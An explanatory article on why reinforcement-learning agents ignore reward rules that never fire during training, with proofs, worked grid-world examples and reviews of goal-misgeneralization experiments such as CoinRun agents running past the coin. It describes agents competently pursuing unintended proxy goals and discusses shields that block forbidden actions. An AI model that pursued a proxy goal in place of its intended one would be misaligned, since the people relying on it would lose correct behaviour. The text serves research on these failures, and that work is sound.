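# How learned agents treat rules that never came up in training

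## What does it mean for a rule to be in the code but not in the training data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment. After each action, a separate piece of code returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. Designers often write the reward code themselves, so it seems a natural place to put a rule. For example, the code can subtract points whenever the agent touches something it must not touch. This works if the agent touches that thing during training. If it never does, the rule is in the code, but the agent has no experience of it.

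In a small example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid at each step. Apples lie on some cells and walls fill others. Entering a cell with an apple gives a reward of +1, entering a cell with a purple crate gives -10, and every other step gives 0. At the start of each training episode (one run of the game, from reset to finish), a generator places apples and walls at random but never places a crate. After training, the designer uses the agent on grids that contain crates.

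The code that hands out +1 and -10 is the *reward function*. The *policy* is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Here it takes a picture of the grid and gives a probability for each of the four moves. The *training distribution* is the set of situations the agent met while learning and how often each occurred. Here it includes many arrangements of apples and walls but no crates. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the situations the agent meets in training and those it meets in use. A grid with a crate is *out of distribution*, meaning outside the training range. The crate penalty is an *untriggered rule*, a rule in the reward function whose condition never came true during training.

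### Three ways a rule can be missing from experience

In the grid world as described, the object simply does not exist in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a vocabulary for this. They compare a true goal R with a proxy goal R̃, a different reward function that calls for similar behaviour in most training situations. A level θ (one particular grid) is *non-distinguishing* when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

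$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V is the expected return, the sum of rewards policy π can expect in that level, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Let R be the full apple-and-crate reward and R̃ the same function without the crate line. On a grid without crates, R and R̃ are equal at every step, so the condition holds and training on that level provides no signal against the proxy.

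A crate in a far corner of the grid changes nothing, because no short route to an apple passes through it. If the crate is on one of two equally short routes, some proxy-optimal policies run over it and others happen to miss it. If it blocks the only short route, they all run over it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment, and they worry most about cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. Their remedy assumes that the designer can train on distinguishing levels after finding them, so it doesn't apply to the apple world, where α is zero.

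*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma. If two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment, a training method that guarantees only a capable agent that does well in those environments may produce one that pursues the other objective instead of the intended one. Both results establish what can happen without giving its probability.

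A rule can also go untriggered when its object is present throughout training. Suppose the generator puts a crate in one grid out of ten, always at the end of a passage that holds no apples. Purple cells now appear in the agent's observations, so crates are not new to it. But the data of reinforcement learning are transitions (state, action, reward, next state), as *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) notes, and if the agent never goes to the end of the passage, no transition includes the -10 reward. Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every pair of state and action, is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if the agent visits each pair infinitely often, a condition restated in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human overseers who block an agent's dangerous moves, notes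 that ordinary agents avoid catastrophic actions only after trying them. A training log without crate collisions therefore doesn't show whether the agent avoids crates or just has no reason to go near them.

Finally, the agent may hit crates early on, learn to avoid them, and then forget the lesson. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. Such an agent typically learns from a buffer of recent transitions. As it improves, it stops hitting crates, and the old -10 transitions drop out of the buffer. Updates for other situations keep changing the shared weights that encoded the danger, so the network can lose the lesson, whereas a table would keep the old entry unchanged. *Trial without Error* reports this in the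 video game Pong. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Catastrophic attempts declined only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that the cause was continued learning rather than just randomness in the choice of actions.

More recent evidence comes from *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which an agent learned to solve a grid-crossing task 80% of the time and then trained on an empty grid until its success rate at crossing fell to 10% or less. The experimenters repeated this cycle with ten random seeds. The agent lost and relearned the skill every time, although with six of the seeds forgetting took longer as training went on. The parallel is imperfect because the agent forgot a skill, not a penalty. A rule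 that fired early in training is also not strictly untriggered, but by the end of training the agent's recent data contain no more trace of it than if it had never fired.

### Four places where a rule can stand

So far the crate rule is only in the reward code, which the acting policy normally can't access. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the reward function as usually being a black box: the agent can obtain the reward for its current situation but can't see the structure of the code that computes it. The apple agent therefore receives zeros and ones, which don't reveal that the code has another branch with a -10 in it. Since somebody had to program the function anyway, Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide it from the agent. To speed up learning, they propose *reward machines*, small state machines that show the agent the stages of a task. Showing an agent its reward code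 thus takes a deliberate design step, which most systems omit.

A rule can also appear in text that the model trained on, such as a manual that warns against purple crates. An agent trained only on pictures of grids has no such text. A language model may have trained on a great deal of it, but keeps only what training left in its weights, not the text itself. What remains can still affect its behaviour. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite experiments in which language models changed their outputs to match descriptions of AI systems in their training data, even when the descriptions contained no sample outputs.

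Instructions given at run time are the most visible of all, because they are part of the policy's input, but the policy may still not follow them. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate simple sums and to ask the user for any unknown variable. The prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, and its ten worked examples each had exactly two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. It followed the pattern in the examples, which always included a question, instead of the written instruction.

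The remaining place for a rule is outside the policy, in a *shield*, a separate program that blocks rule-breaking actions while the agent runs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes similar mechanisms, including a safety filter that monitors the system during training, verification and use. A shield in the apple world would check each proposed move against the map and cancel any that led onto a crate. This works even if the policy has no information about crates, and the policy may keep proposing the forbidden move indefinitely. *Trial without Error* used the number of blocked attempts to estimate how many catastrophes would follow if someone switched off the blocking.

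### Right code, silent experience

An untriggered rule is easy to confuse with *reward misspecification*, in which the reward function itself fails to express what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of misspecification in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, her training grid has none, and her reward function includes no penalty for it. On a test grid with lava, a robot that optimises her function drives straight through it.

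Neither world contains the dangerous object during training, but the apple-world reward function includes a rule about crates, while the Lavaland function has no rule about lava. Someone reviewing the Lavaland function might notice the omission, whereas someone reviewing the apple-world function would find the crate rule correct and approve it. Behaviour in training doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that, in their own example, a lava-avoiding reward would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free grid. The distinction matters for a *planner*, an agent that predicts the results of possible actions and scores them before it acts. If it scores them with the written reward function and recognises the objects it meets, it has a reason to walk round the crate but none to avoid the lava.

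"The code is right" is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because a branch that never ran in training has not been tested. A typing error in the colour check would have gone unnoticed throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal on distinguishing levels, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Even without a typing error, the penalty may not express what the designer meant. With a penalty of -10, an agent would still gain by touching a crate to reach eleven apples behind it (ignoring the discount on later rewards), so if the designer meant an absolute ban, the reward function was misspecified from the start.

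### Two ways to go wrong when the crate arrives

When the trained agent meets its first crate, it may fail incompetently or competently. Ngo and colleagues define *capability misgeneralization* as acting incompetently out of distribution. For example, an apple agent whose network responds erratically to purple might move back and forth between two cells until time runs out. In *goal misgeneralization*, the policy competently advances an unintended goal on the new distribution. In this case, the apple agent takes the shortest route to every apple, over any crate in the way, as if its only goal were to collect apples.

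An agent that fails competently can easily score lower than one that fails incompetently. On a grid with six apples and two crates along the route, the shuffling agent scores 0 and the efficient one scores 6 - 20 = -14. Shah and colleagues also found that the competent failure was worse in a 3D world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had learned to follow an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles well and repeatedly incurred penalties by following that partner, even though it could observe its past reward.

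Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward used in training, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward that the agent appears to optimise. Their formal test compares how well two models explain the agent's path, one of an agent pursuing some reward and one of a device following a fixed policy with no aim. If the first explains the path better and the true reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would enable it to do the task. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal. An apple agent that had learned to walk round walls would probably meet Shah and colleagues'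 capability requirement. One trained on open grids, with no practice at detours, might not, and its collisions would then count as a failure of capability.

### Which part of the world changes

The arrival of a crate is a distribution shift, but that phrase alone leaves open what has shifted. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of interaction into five factors:

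$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The letters stand for the state, the observation, the action, the next state and the reward. Each factor has its own generating function, and under this definition a shift requires at least one of these functions to change. At the start of an episode, the first factor is the initial-state distribution, p(s₀).

| Component | A change of this kind in the apple world |
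|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution, p(s₀) | Crates stand on the grid when the episode begins |
| Observation mechanism, p(o \| s) | A faulty camera shows apples as purple |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | An engineer stores the network at lower numerical precision, and some moves change |
| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | Crates drop onto the grid in mid-episode |
| Reward mechanism, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The designer changes the crate penalty from -10 to -50 |

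Wibowo and colleagues treat any layout fixed at reset as part of the initial state, so a crate that is present from the first step changes the initial-state distribution p(s₀) but not the reward mechanism. The agent receives a reward of -10 for the first time, but the function that produces it is the same one that ran throughout training. A monitor that compared the reward code before and after deployment would detect no change. Because the change happens between training and use, they would class it as out-of-distribution generalization. Their other label, non-stationarity, is for changes during ongoing interaction.

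*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* divides shifts more coarsely, into sensory shifts, which alter the observation, and semantic shifts, which alter the dynamics. Read literally, this scheme would class the crate as a sensory shift, along with nightfall for an agent trained by day. The five-part scheme is more useful here because it separates changes to the contents of the grid from changes to the camera.

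Even so, knowing that the shift is in p(s₀) doesn't tell us much about how hard it will be. Putting apples in unfamiliar positions also changes p(s₀), and an agent's success there is no evidence that it can handle crates. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from CARLA, a driving simulator where both weather and road layout belong to the initial state. SVEA, a training method meant to make agents robust to visual change, scored about 8% above its training level under mild weather changes and about 96% below it on new road layouts. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training levels off published curves, but small errors would not close a gap this wide.

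## Why does a penalty that never fires leave the policy unchanged?

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms compute their updates from rewards that the agent has received. If the agent never enters a crate cell, the updates never use the -10 penalty, so a designer could change it to any other number and still get the same policy. The proof is short, but it relies on conditions that some training methods break.

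### What the update contains

Policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions followed by more reward than expected and lower that of the others, show this most directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of them under the name REINFORCE. In a common modern form, the update to the policy's weights θ after one episode of the apple game is

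$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step t, and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards the agent received from that step to the end of the episode. The baseline b is an estimate of what the agent would usually get, and the learning rate α sets the size of the change. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely in that situation.

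Suppose the agent turns left at a fork, where the baseline is 0.6, and picks up one apple before the episode ends. The return minus the baseline is 1 - 0.6 = 0.4, so the update makes a left turn at that fork a little more likely. With a crate on the same route, the difference would be -9 - 0.6 = -9.6, a push 24 times as strong against turning left. If the generator places no crates, that update never happens in training.

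The policy gradient formula uses the numbers that the reward function returned, but not the function itself. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, explains why in its derivation. The environment does not depend on the policy's weights, so the gradients of its functions with respect to those weights, including the reward function's, are zero and drop out. In the tutorial's code, reward enters on a single line, where the program carries out an action and receives an observation, a numerical reward and a flag for the end of the episode. Williams notes that the expected reward is a definite function of the weights, but one unknown to the learning system.

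### Identical rewards give identical runs

In the apple world, one agent trains on R, the reward function with the crate penalty, and another trains on R̃, which may score crates in any way. Both start with the same initial weights and use the same algorithm and random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random choices). If the algorithm obtains rewards only by taking steps in the environment, and R and R̃ agree on every transition the R-agent visits during training, then both agents learn the same policy.

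The proof is by induction on the number of training steps. Both runs start with the same weights, the same grid and the same sequence of random numbers. Suppose they still match after k steps. The two policies then assign the same probabilities to the four moves, so the same random number selects the same move, and the environment produces the same next state. The R-agent has visited this transition, so by assumption both reward functions return the same reward. The update then has the same inputs in both runs and produces the same new weights. The runs therefore match after k + 1 steps too, and at every step until training ends.

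The assumption mentions only the R-agent's visits, which is enough because the other agent can't go somewhere else and find a different reward there. It would have to receive a different reward on the R-agent's path before it could leave that path.

If no training grid contains a crate, the assumption holds for every crate score. A penalty of -1,000 produces a network with exactly the same weights as a penalty of -10 or a bonus of +10. If the trained agent runs over its first crate, the designer therefore has no grounds for thinking that a larger penalty would have stopped it. The penalty also can't be the reason if the agent walks round the crate instead.

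Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so two runs with the same seed may diverge. The result then applies to probabilities rather than single runs, and training on R is exactly as likely to produce any given policy as training on R̃. If training includes crates, but only at the end of an unrewarding passage, whether the assumption holds depends on the run. Once the agent enters the passage and touches a crate, the assumption fails and the two trainings can diverge.

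Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a more general version. If two reward functions produce the same data, anything a program can compute from those data will also be the same for both. They use the term *mask* for letting the reward vary freely on some set of transitions. Even if someone observed the exact return of every possible trajectory from the training environment's starting states, which is far more than any real agent experiences, a mask would remain over all transitions unreachable from those states. *Potential shaping*, which moves reward between steps in a way that cancels out over a whole trajectory, would also remain undetermined. The mask covers crate collisions, so longer training on the same grids provides no information about their reward.

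### Q-learning and learned rewards

The Q-learning update refers to actions that the agent did not take, so it might seem to escape the result. Lipton and colleagues write the target, the number towards which the estimate for the latest action moves, as

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

where $r_t$ is again the reward received and γ is the discount on later rewards. The maximum does run over all four moves from the next state, including moves the agent has never made there. But it uses the network's current estimates for those moves and makes no call to the reward code. An agent that stands beside a crate for the first time therefore has a value estimate for stepping onto it, and that estimate comes entirely from crate-free grids. The proof carries over unchanged. It also covers agents that store transitions and replay them later, since the stored rewards are the same in both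 runs, and the value networks that many policy gradient methods fit to observed returns and use as a baseline.

Some systems put a *reward model* between the environment and the agent, a network that learns from examples to predict rewards. If none of the examples contains a crate, R and R̃ lead to the same reward model and so the same policy. The model will still output some number for a picture of a crate. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, a learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to extend patterns in some ways rather than others.

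The difference between the environments can be small. Suppose the floor is dry in training, so "up" always moves the agent up, but wet in use, so the agent sometimes slides into the cell beside it. The agent knows both cells from training, but it never chose "up" and landed sideways. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from Q-values, or from anything computed from them, can take any value for that transition. Their theorem concerns rewards that depend on where the agent lands, as the crate penalty does.

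Other kinds of data can convey the rule without a collision. In one model that Skalse and colleagues study, people compare pairs of recordings and usually pick the one with the higher return. If every recording starts from a training grid, no number of comparisons can determine the crate penalty. If recordings can start anywhere, including on a grid with a crate that the agent has never visited, enough comparisons determine the reward of every transition that the environment's dynamics allow. Demonstrations on grids with crates also help, but an expert who walks round a crate shows only that entering it is not worth it, not how bad it would be. In both cases, a person who knows the rule has to apply it to a crate.

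### Where the proof stops

The proof does not cover an algorithm that runs the reward code on steps the agent has not taken, as a planner does when it uses the written function to score imagined moves. The crate branch then runs even though the agent has not actually hit a crate.

People can also break the assumption by accident. If a designer trains twenty agents, scores them all on grids with crates and keeps the best, the penalty affects which policy is chosen, even though it never affected an update. If an engineer divides all rewards by the largest penalty in the code, changing the crate penalty from -10 to -50 makes each apple count for a fifth as much. The two runs then differ, but the agent learns nothing more about crates from the larger penalty.

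Even an algorithm that consults the reward of untaken actions may hardly respond to it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradients that average over every possible output of a model instead of a sample. Each output contributes in proportion to its own probability, so one that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect on the result. Suppose two reward functions differ only on some set of outputs. The two trained policies then stay within a distance ε of each other (no set of outputs differs in probability by more than ε) up to training time T, provided that the initial policy gives the disputed outputs a total probability of at most

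$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here Δ is the largest disagreement between the two rewards and B is the length of the longest *feature vector*, the list of numbers that describes an output. The bound tightens very quickly as T increases. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the permitted probability is about 5 in 10 million at T = 1 and 2 in 100 billion at T = 2. The theorem guarantees little for long training, and it covers only a single situation with a simple policy, a much simpler setting than a grid world. Its mechanism is more useful than its numbers because it explains how an algorithm can fail to learn a rule about an available but very unlikely action, even with full access to the penalty.

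### An input that is always zero

So the penalty makes no difference to the trained agent. The agent's behavior at a crate depends on how the crate appears in its input. The easiest case is a policy with a separate input for crates, which is 1 if there is a crate on a given path and 0 otherwise.

Let each action k have a score, or *logit*, that is a weighted sum of the inputs, $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}x_j$. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities $\pi_k$ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Grosse and Ba, in *Lecture 20*, slides for a University of Toronto course, work out the REINFORCE update for softmax policies. For a weighted sum, the derivative of the score with respect to a weight is just the input it multiplies, so the update becomes

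$$\Delta w_{kj} = \alpha\, r\,(a_k - \pi_k)\,x_j$$

where $a_k$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. If $x_j$ is 0, the change is 0, whatever the reward. A crate input that is 0 throughout training leaves its weight at its starting value. Williams obtains the same form for every unit in a network of random binary units, and in an ordinary deep network the gradient of a first-layer weight contains the same factor $x_j$. Extra layers therefore don't rescue the rule.

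Many designers add *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update. If each update removes one part in 10,000, the crate weight keeps 37% of its starting value after 10,000 updates and about 0.005% after 100,000. It ends up close to 0, so a crate has almost no effect on the scores.

Suppose the agent reaches a fork where a short and a long path lead to the same apple. Because later rewards count slightly less, training has taught it to prefer the short path, whose logit is 3 higher. It therefore takes the short path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. If a crate then appears on the short path, a crate weight of 0 leaves both the logit difference and the probability unchanged. The short path now returns 1 - 10 = -9 and the long one +1. Ignoring the discount, the agent's expected return is 0.953 × (-9) + 0.047 × 1, or about -8.5, compared with +1 for an agent that always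 takes the long path.

Without weight decay, the crate weight keeps its random starting value, which might be 0.5 or -0.5. The table also includes two larger negative weights for comparison.

| Crate weight | Lead of the short path | Probability of the short path | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 3.5 | 0.971 | -8.7 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.953 | -8.5 |
| -0.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 | -8.2 |
| -3 | 0 | 0.5 | -4 |
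| -6 | -3 | 0.047 | +0.5 |

A leftover weight between -0.5 and 0.5 keeps the probability between 0.92 and 0.97. The crate weight would have to reach -3 before the agent became indifferent between the paths, and -6 before it preferred the long path as strongly as it now prefers the short one. Weights that large are unlikely to arise by chance if the initial ones are around 0.5 in size.

### When the crate is part of a picture

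An agent that receives images has no separate input for crates. A crate appears as pixel values, and training on apples and walls has already changed the weights on many of them. Suppose a policy uses only the red, green and blue values of the cell ahead to decide whether to step onto it. Floors are black (0, 0, 0), apples are red (1, 0, 0), walls are green (0, 1, 0) and crates are purple (0.5, 0, 0.5). If the weights start at zero and training gives apples a logit of +2 and walls a logit of -2, the weights end up at 2 on red and -2 on green. The weight on blue stays at 0 because no training cell contained any blue. A purple crate therefore gets a logit of 0.5 × 2 = +1, half that of an apple, and the agent steps onto it with a probability of 0.73.

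If the walls are grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead, the same logits for apples and walls require different weights. Each update adds a multiple of a colour the agent has met, so the weights must be a combination of apple red and wall grey. The only combination that gives those logits is 2 on red, -3 on green and -3 on blue. The crate's logit is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (-3) = -0.5, and the probability of stepping onto it falls to 0.38. The agent has gone from mildly favouring crates to mildly avoiding them because the wall colour changed, not because of the -10 penalty.

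Under Shang and colleagues' general rule for softmax policies, an output's logit changes partly because of its own reward and partly because of other outputs' rewards, with each other output's effect proportional to the overlap between the two feature vectors. The logit of an output that the policy has never produced can therefore change a lot during training, along with the logits of similar outputs. The same arithmetic applies to the crate, although it is an input rather than an output. *Trial without Error* acknowledges that a model-free agent (one without a model of its environment) can also learn to avoid a catastrophic action by trying "a similar action".

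An agent that avoids crates in a test may be treating them as a kind of wall. Its behaviour would then be right for a reason unrelated to the rule, and it might collide again with crates that look less like walls. In deep networks it is much harder to predict which similarities will affect an agent's behaviour, so experimenters have tested this in mazes by making agents choose between matching an object's colour and matching its shape.

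### Crates that almost never appear

So far the generator has placed no crates at all. Suppose it places one in a fraction p of episodes, independently each time. The chance that N episodes contain none is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

With p = 1/100,000 and N = 100,000, a training run contains one crate on average, but about 37% of runs contain none. The invariance proof applies in full to those runs. Reducing the chance of seeing no crate to 5% takes about 300,000 episodes. For the penalty to fire, the agent must also touch the crate. If that happens in only one crate episode out of ten, the effective p is one in a million, and about 90% of 100,000-episode runs contain no collision.

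A single collision also changes the policy very little. In the fork example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the baseline is 0, and only the crate weight changes. An agent that takes the short path over the crate gets a return of -9. The update multiplies this return by the learning rate and by 1 - 0.953 = 0.047, which is small because the policy already chose the short path with probability 0.953. The weight moves from 0 to -0.043, and the probability of the short path falls from 0.953 to 0.951. On average, it takes 27 episodes with a crate on the short path to make the two paths equally likely, or 2.7 million episodes in total if such a crate appears once in 100,000 episodes. A higher learning rate would reduce this number but make every other weight less stable.

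Weight decay makes this worse. At one update per episode and the decay rate assumed above, the agent would lose nearly everything it learned from the first collision by the time the next crate appeared, 100,000 episodes later. An agent can therefore see a case in training without the rule having any lasting effect.

### Hazards the agent has learned to avoid

An agent can also make a hazard rare by learning to avoid it. In the Pong experiment in *Trial without Error*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. While a human oversaw the agent, it attempted this about once every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, once the agent had learned to keep away, the rate was closer to one in 100,000.

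Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the forgetting that can follow. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn, and receives a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A good policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so once falls disappear from the recent data, the network has no examples there that show why it shouldn't keep going right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network's failure rate levelled off instead of approaching zero.

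Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, drawn from separate stores, and the store of dangerous states never discards any. The algorithm multiplies the estimated probability by a constant and subtracts the result from the Q-learning target. In Adventure Seeker, all agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Results on Atari were less uniform. The agents earned more reward in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but had fewer catastrophes only in Asteroids; in Seaquest the catastrophe rate was similar. But the fear network learns from catastrophes that have already happened, and in an apple world without crates its store of dangerous states would stay empty. The method therefore can't teach an agent a rule that never fired, though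 it helps the agent retain one it has already learned.

*Trial without Error* tested the effect again with a different algorithm. In one condition, the experimenters penalised the Pong agent for catastrophes without blocking them, and made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode. Its catastrophe rate still levelled off above zero, so too small a penalty can't explain the remaining catastrophes. For an agent whose catastrophic actions were blocked, switching off learning cut attempted catastrophes from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode when it sampled actions from its policy, and from 0.079 to 0 when it always took its most probable action.

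The evidence conflicts on whether replaying old accidents more often helps. Lipton and colleagues tried it and found no improvement over an ordinary deep Q-network. The agent in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the experimenters began some episodes from starting points that had led to crashes. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not rise. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) reports that storing safe and unsafe experience separately, and sampling extra from the unsafe store, effectively reduces forgetting, but the separate stores were one of several safety components in that system.

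*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) also found a benefit from changing what the agent replays. Its agents learned to cross an obstacle course with penalised spikes, but later forgot how when they replayed old transitions uniformly or favoured the most surprising ones. The suspected cause was declining exploration during training, which narrowed the data to routes from the starting corner that already avoided the nearby spikes. Sampling from separate tables, organised by event, prevented the forgetting. The results may conflict partly because of what the experiments measured. Average reward can stay level while crashes become rarer, if caution loses as much reward as avoiding crashes saves, so the 2018 result does not show that replay failed to preserve what the agent had learned.

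A large enough memory can prevent forgetting for some time. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), experimenters introduced an object after 500,000 steps and removed it at 1.5 million. After the removal, the agent's *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, showed no increase in error on test episodes. When the experimenters emptied the memory at the same time as they removed the object, the error rose dramatically. This tested prediction, not avoidance, but it supports the idea that missing data causes the forgetting. Lipton and colleagues argue that even an agent that samples uniformly from its entire past will eventually train on almost no dangerous states, because their share keeps shrinking as safe experience accumulates.

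More recent methods have not removed the problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared algorithms in environments whose conditions change over time. Those designed for safety limited violations but forgot more than those designed for continual learning, which committed more violations. Safe EWC, which combines the two approaches, had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tests, but its reward was lower. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studied a similar loss in two language models trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. A modified form of the safety training made the models' safety scores more resistant to the later fine-tuning.

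## What did agents do in experiments when training left out the deciding case?

A penalty that is never triggered during training can't shape an agent's policy. What the agent does when it later meets a case that training left out depends on which features of the training scenes its network came to rely on. Experimenters have studied this by training agents in worlds where two different goals call for the same behaviour, then changing the world so that the goals conflict. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2022, and a 2026 study repeated some of them with language models.

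### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues took most of their environments from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Their agents chose moves from the pixels on the screen and usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game.

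In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the experimenters moved it to a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The training levels had varied in every other way, so the agent had learned to run and jump well in levels it had never seen. But it had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A reward of 10 for reaching the end wall would have produced practically the same training data as a reward of 10 for touching the coin.

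The experimenters then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of only 2%, or about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. On those levels, an agent that runs to the end usually gets nothing, so going for the coin and running to the end no longer earn the same reward. But 2% is still 2,000 times as frequent as a rare hazard such as a crate that appears in one episode out of 100,000.

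An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have attracted them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

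In another of the games, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese always lay in the top right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and made the region larger from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

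The experimenters found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide. One possible reason is that the corner was still a good first guess. A mouse that heads there and then looks around loses little time, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may lose the whole reward. If so, the amount of variety in training matters less than whether the agent loses much by pursuing the wrong goal in those varied cases.

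### An actor and a critic with different goals

The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which picks moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Both use the same image-processing layers. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

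The experimenters let the agent pass through the wall to test whether the actor shared the critic's goal. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped at the wall. The actor instead went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. During training nothing lay beyond the wall, so going right and going to the wall had required the same moves.

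The actor and critic trained together on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin. Inspecting the critic's value estimates may therefore not show how the actor will behave. Even if a critic gave low values to cells with crates, the actor might still enter them.

### A gem of the right colour

The coin and cheese experiments put familiar objects in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent on objects it had never seen. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where the only path to the gem crossed the red line. With that many trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

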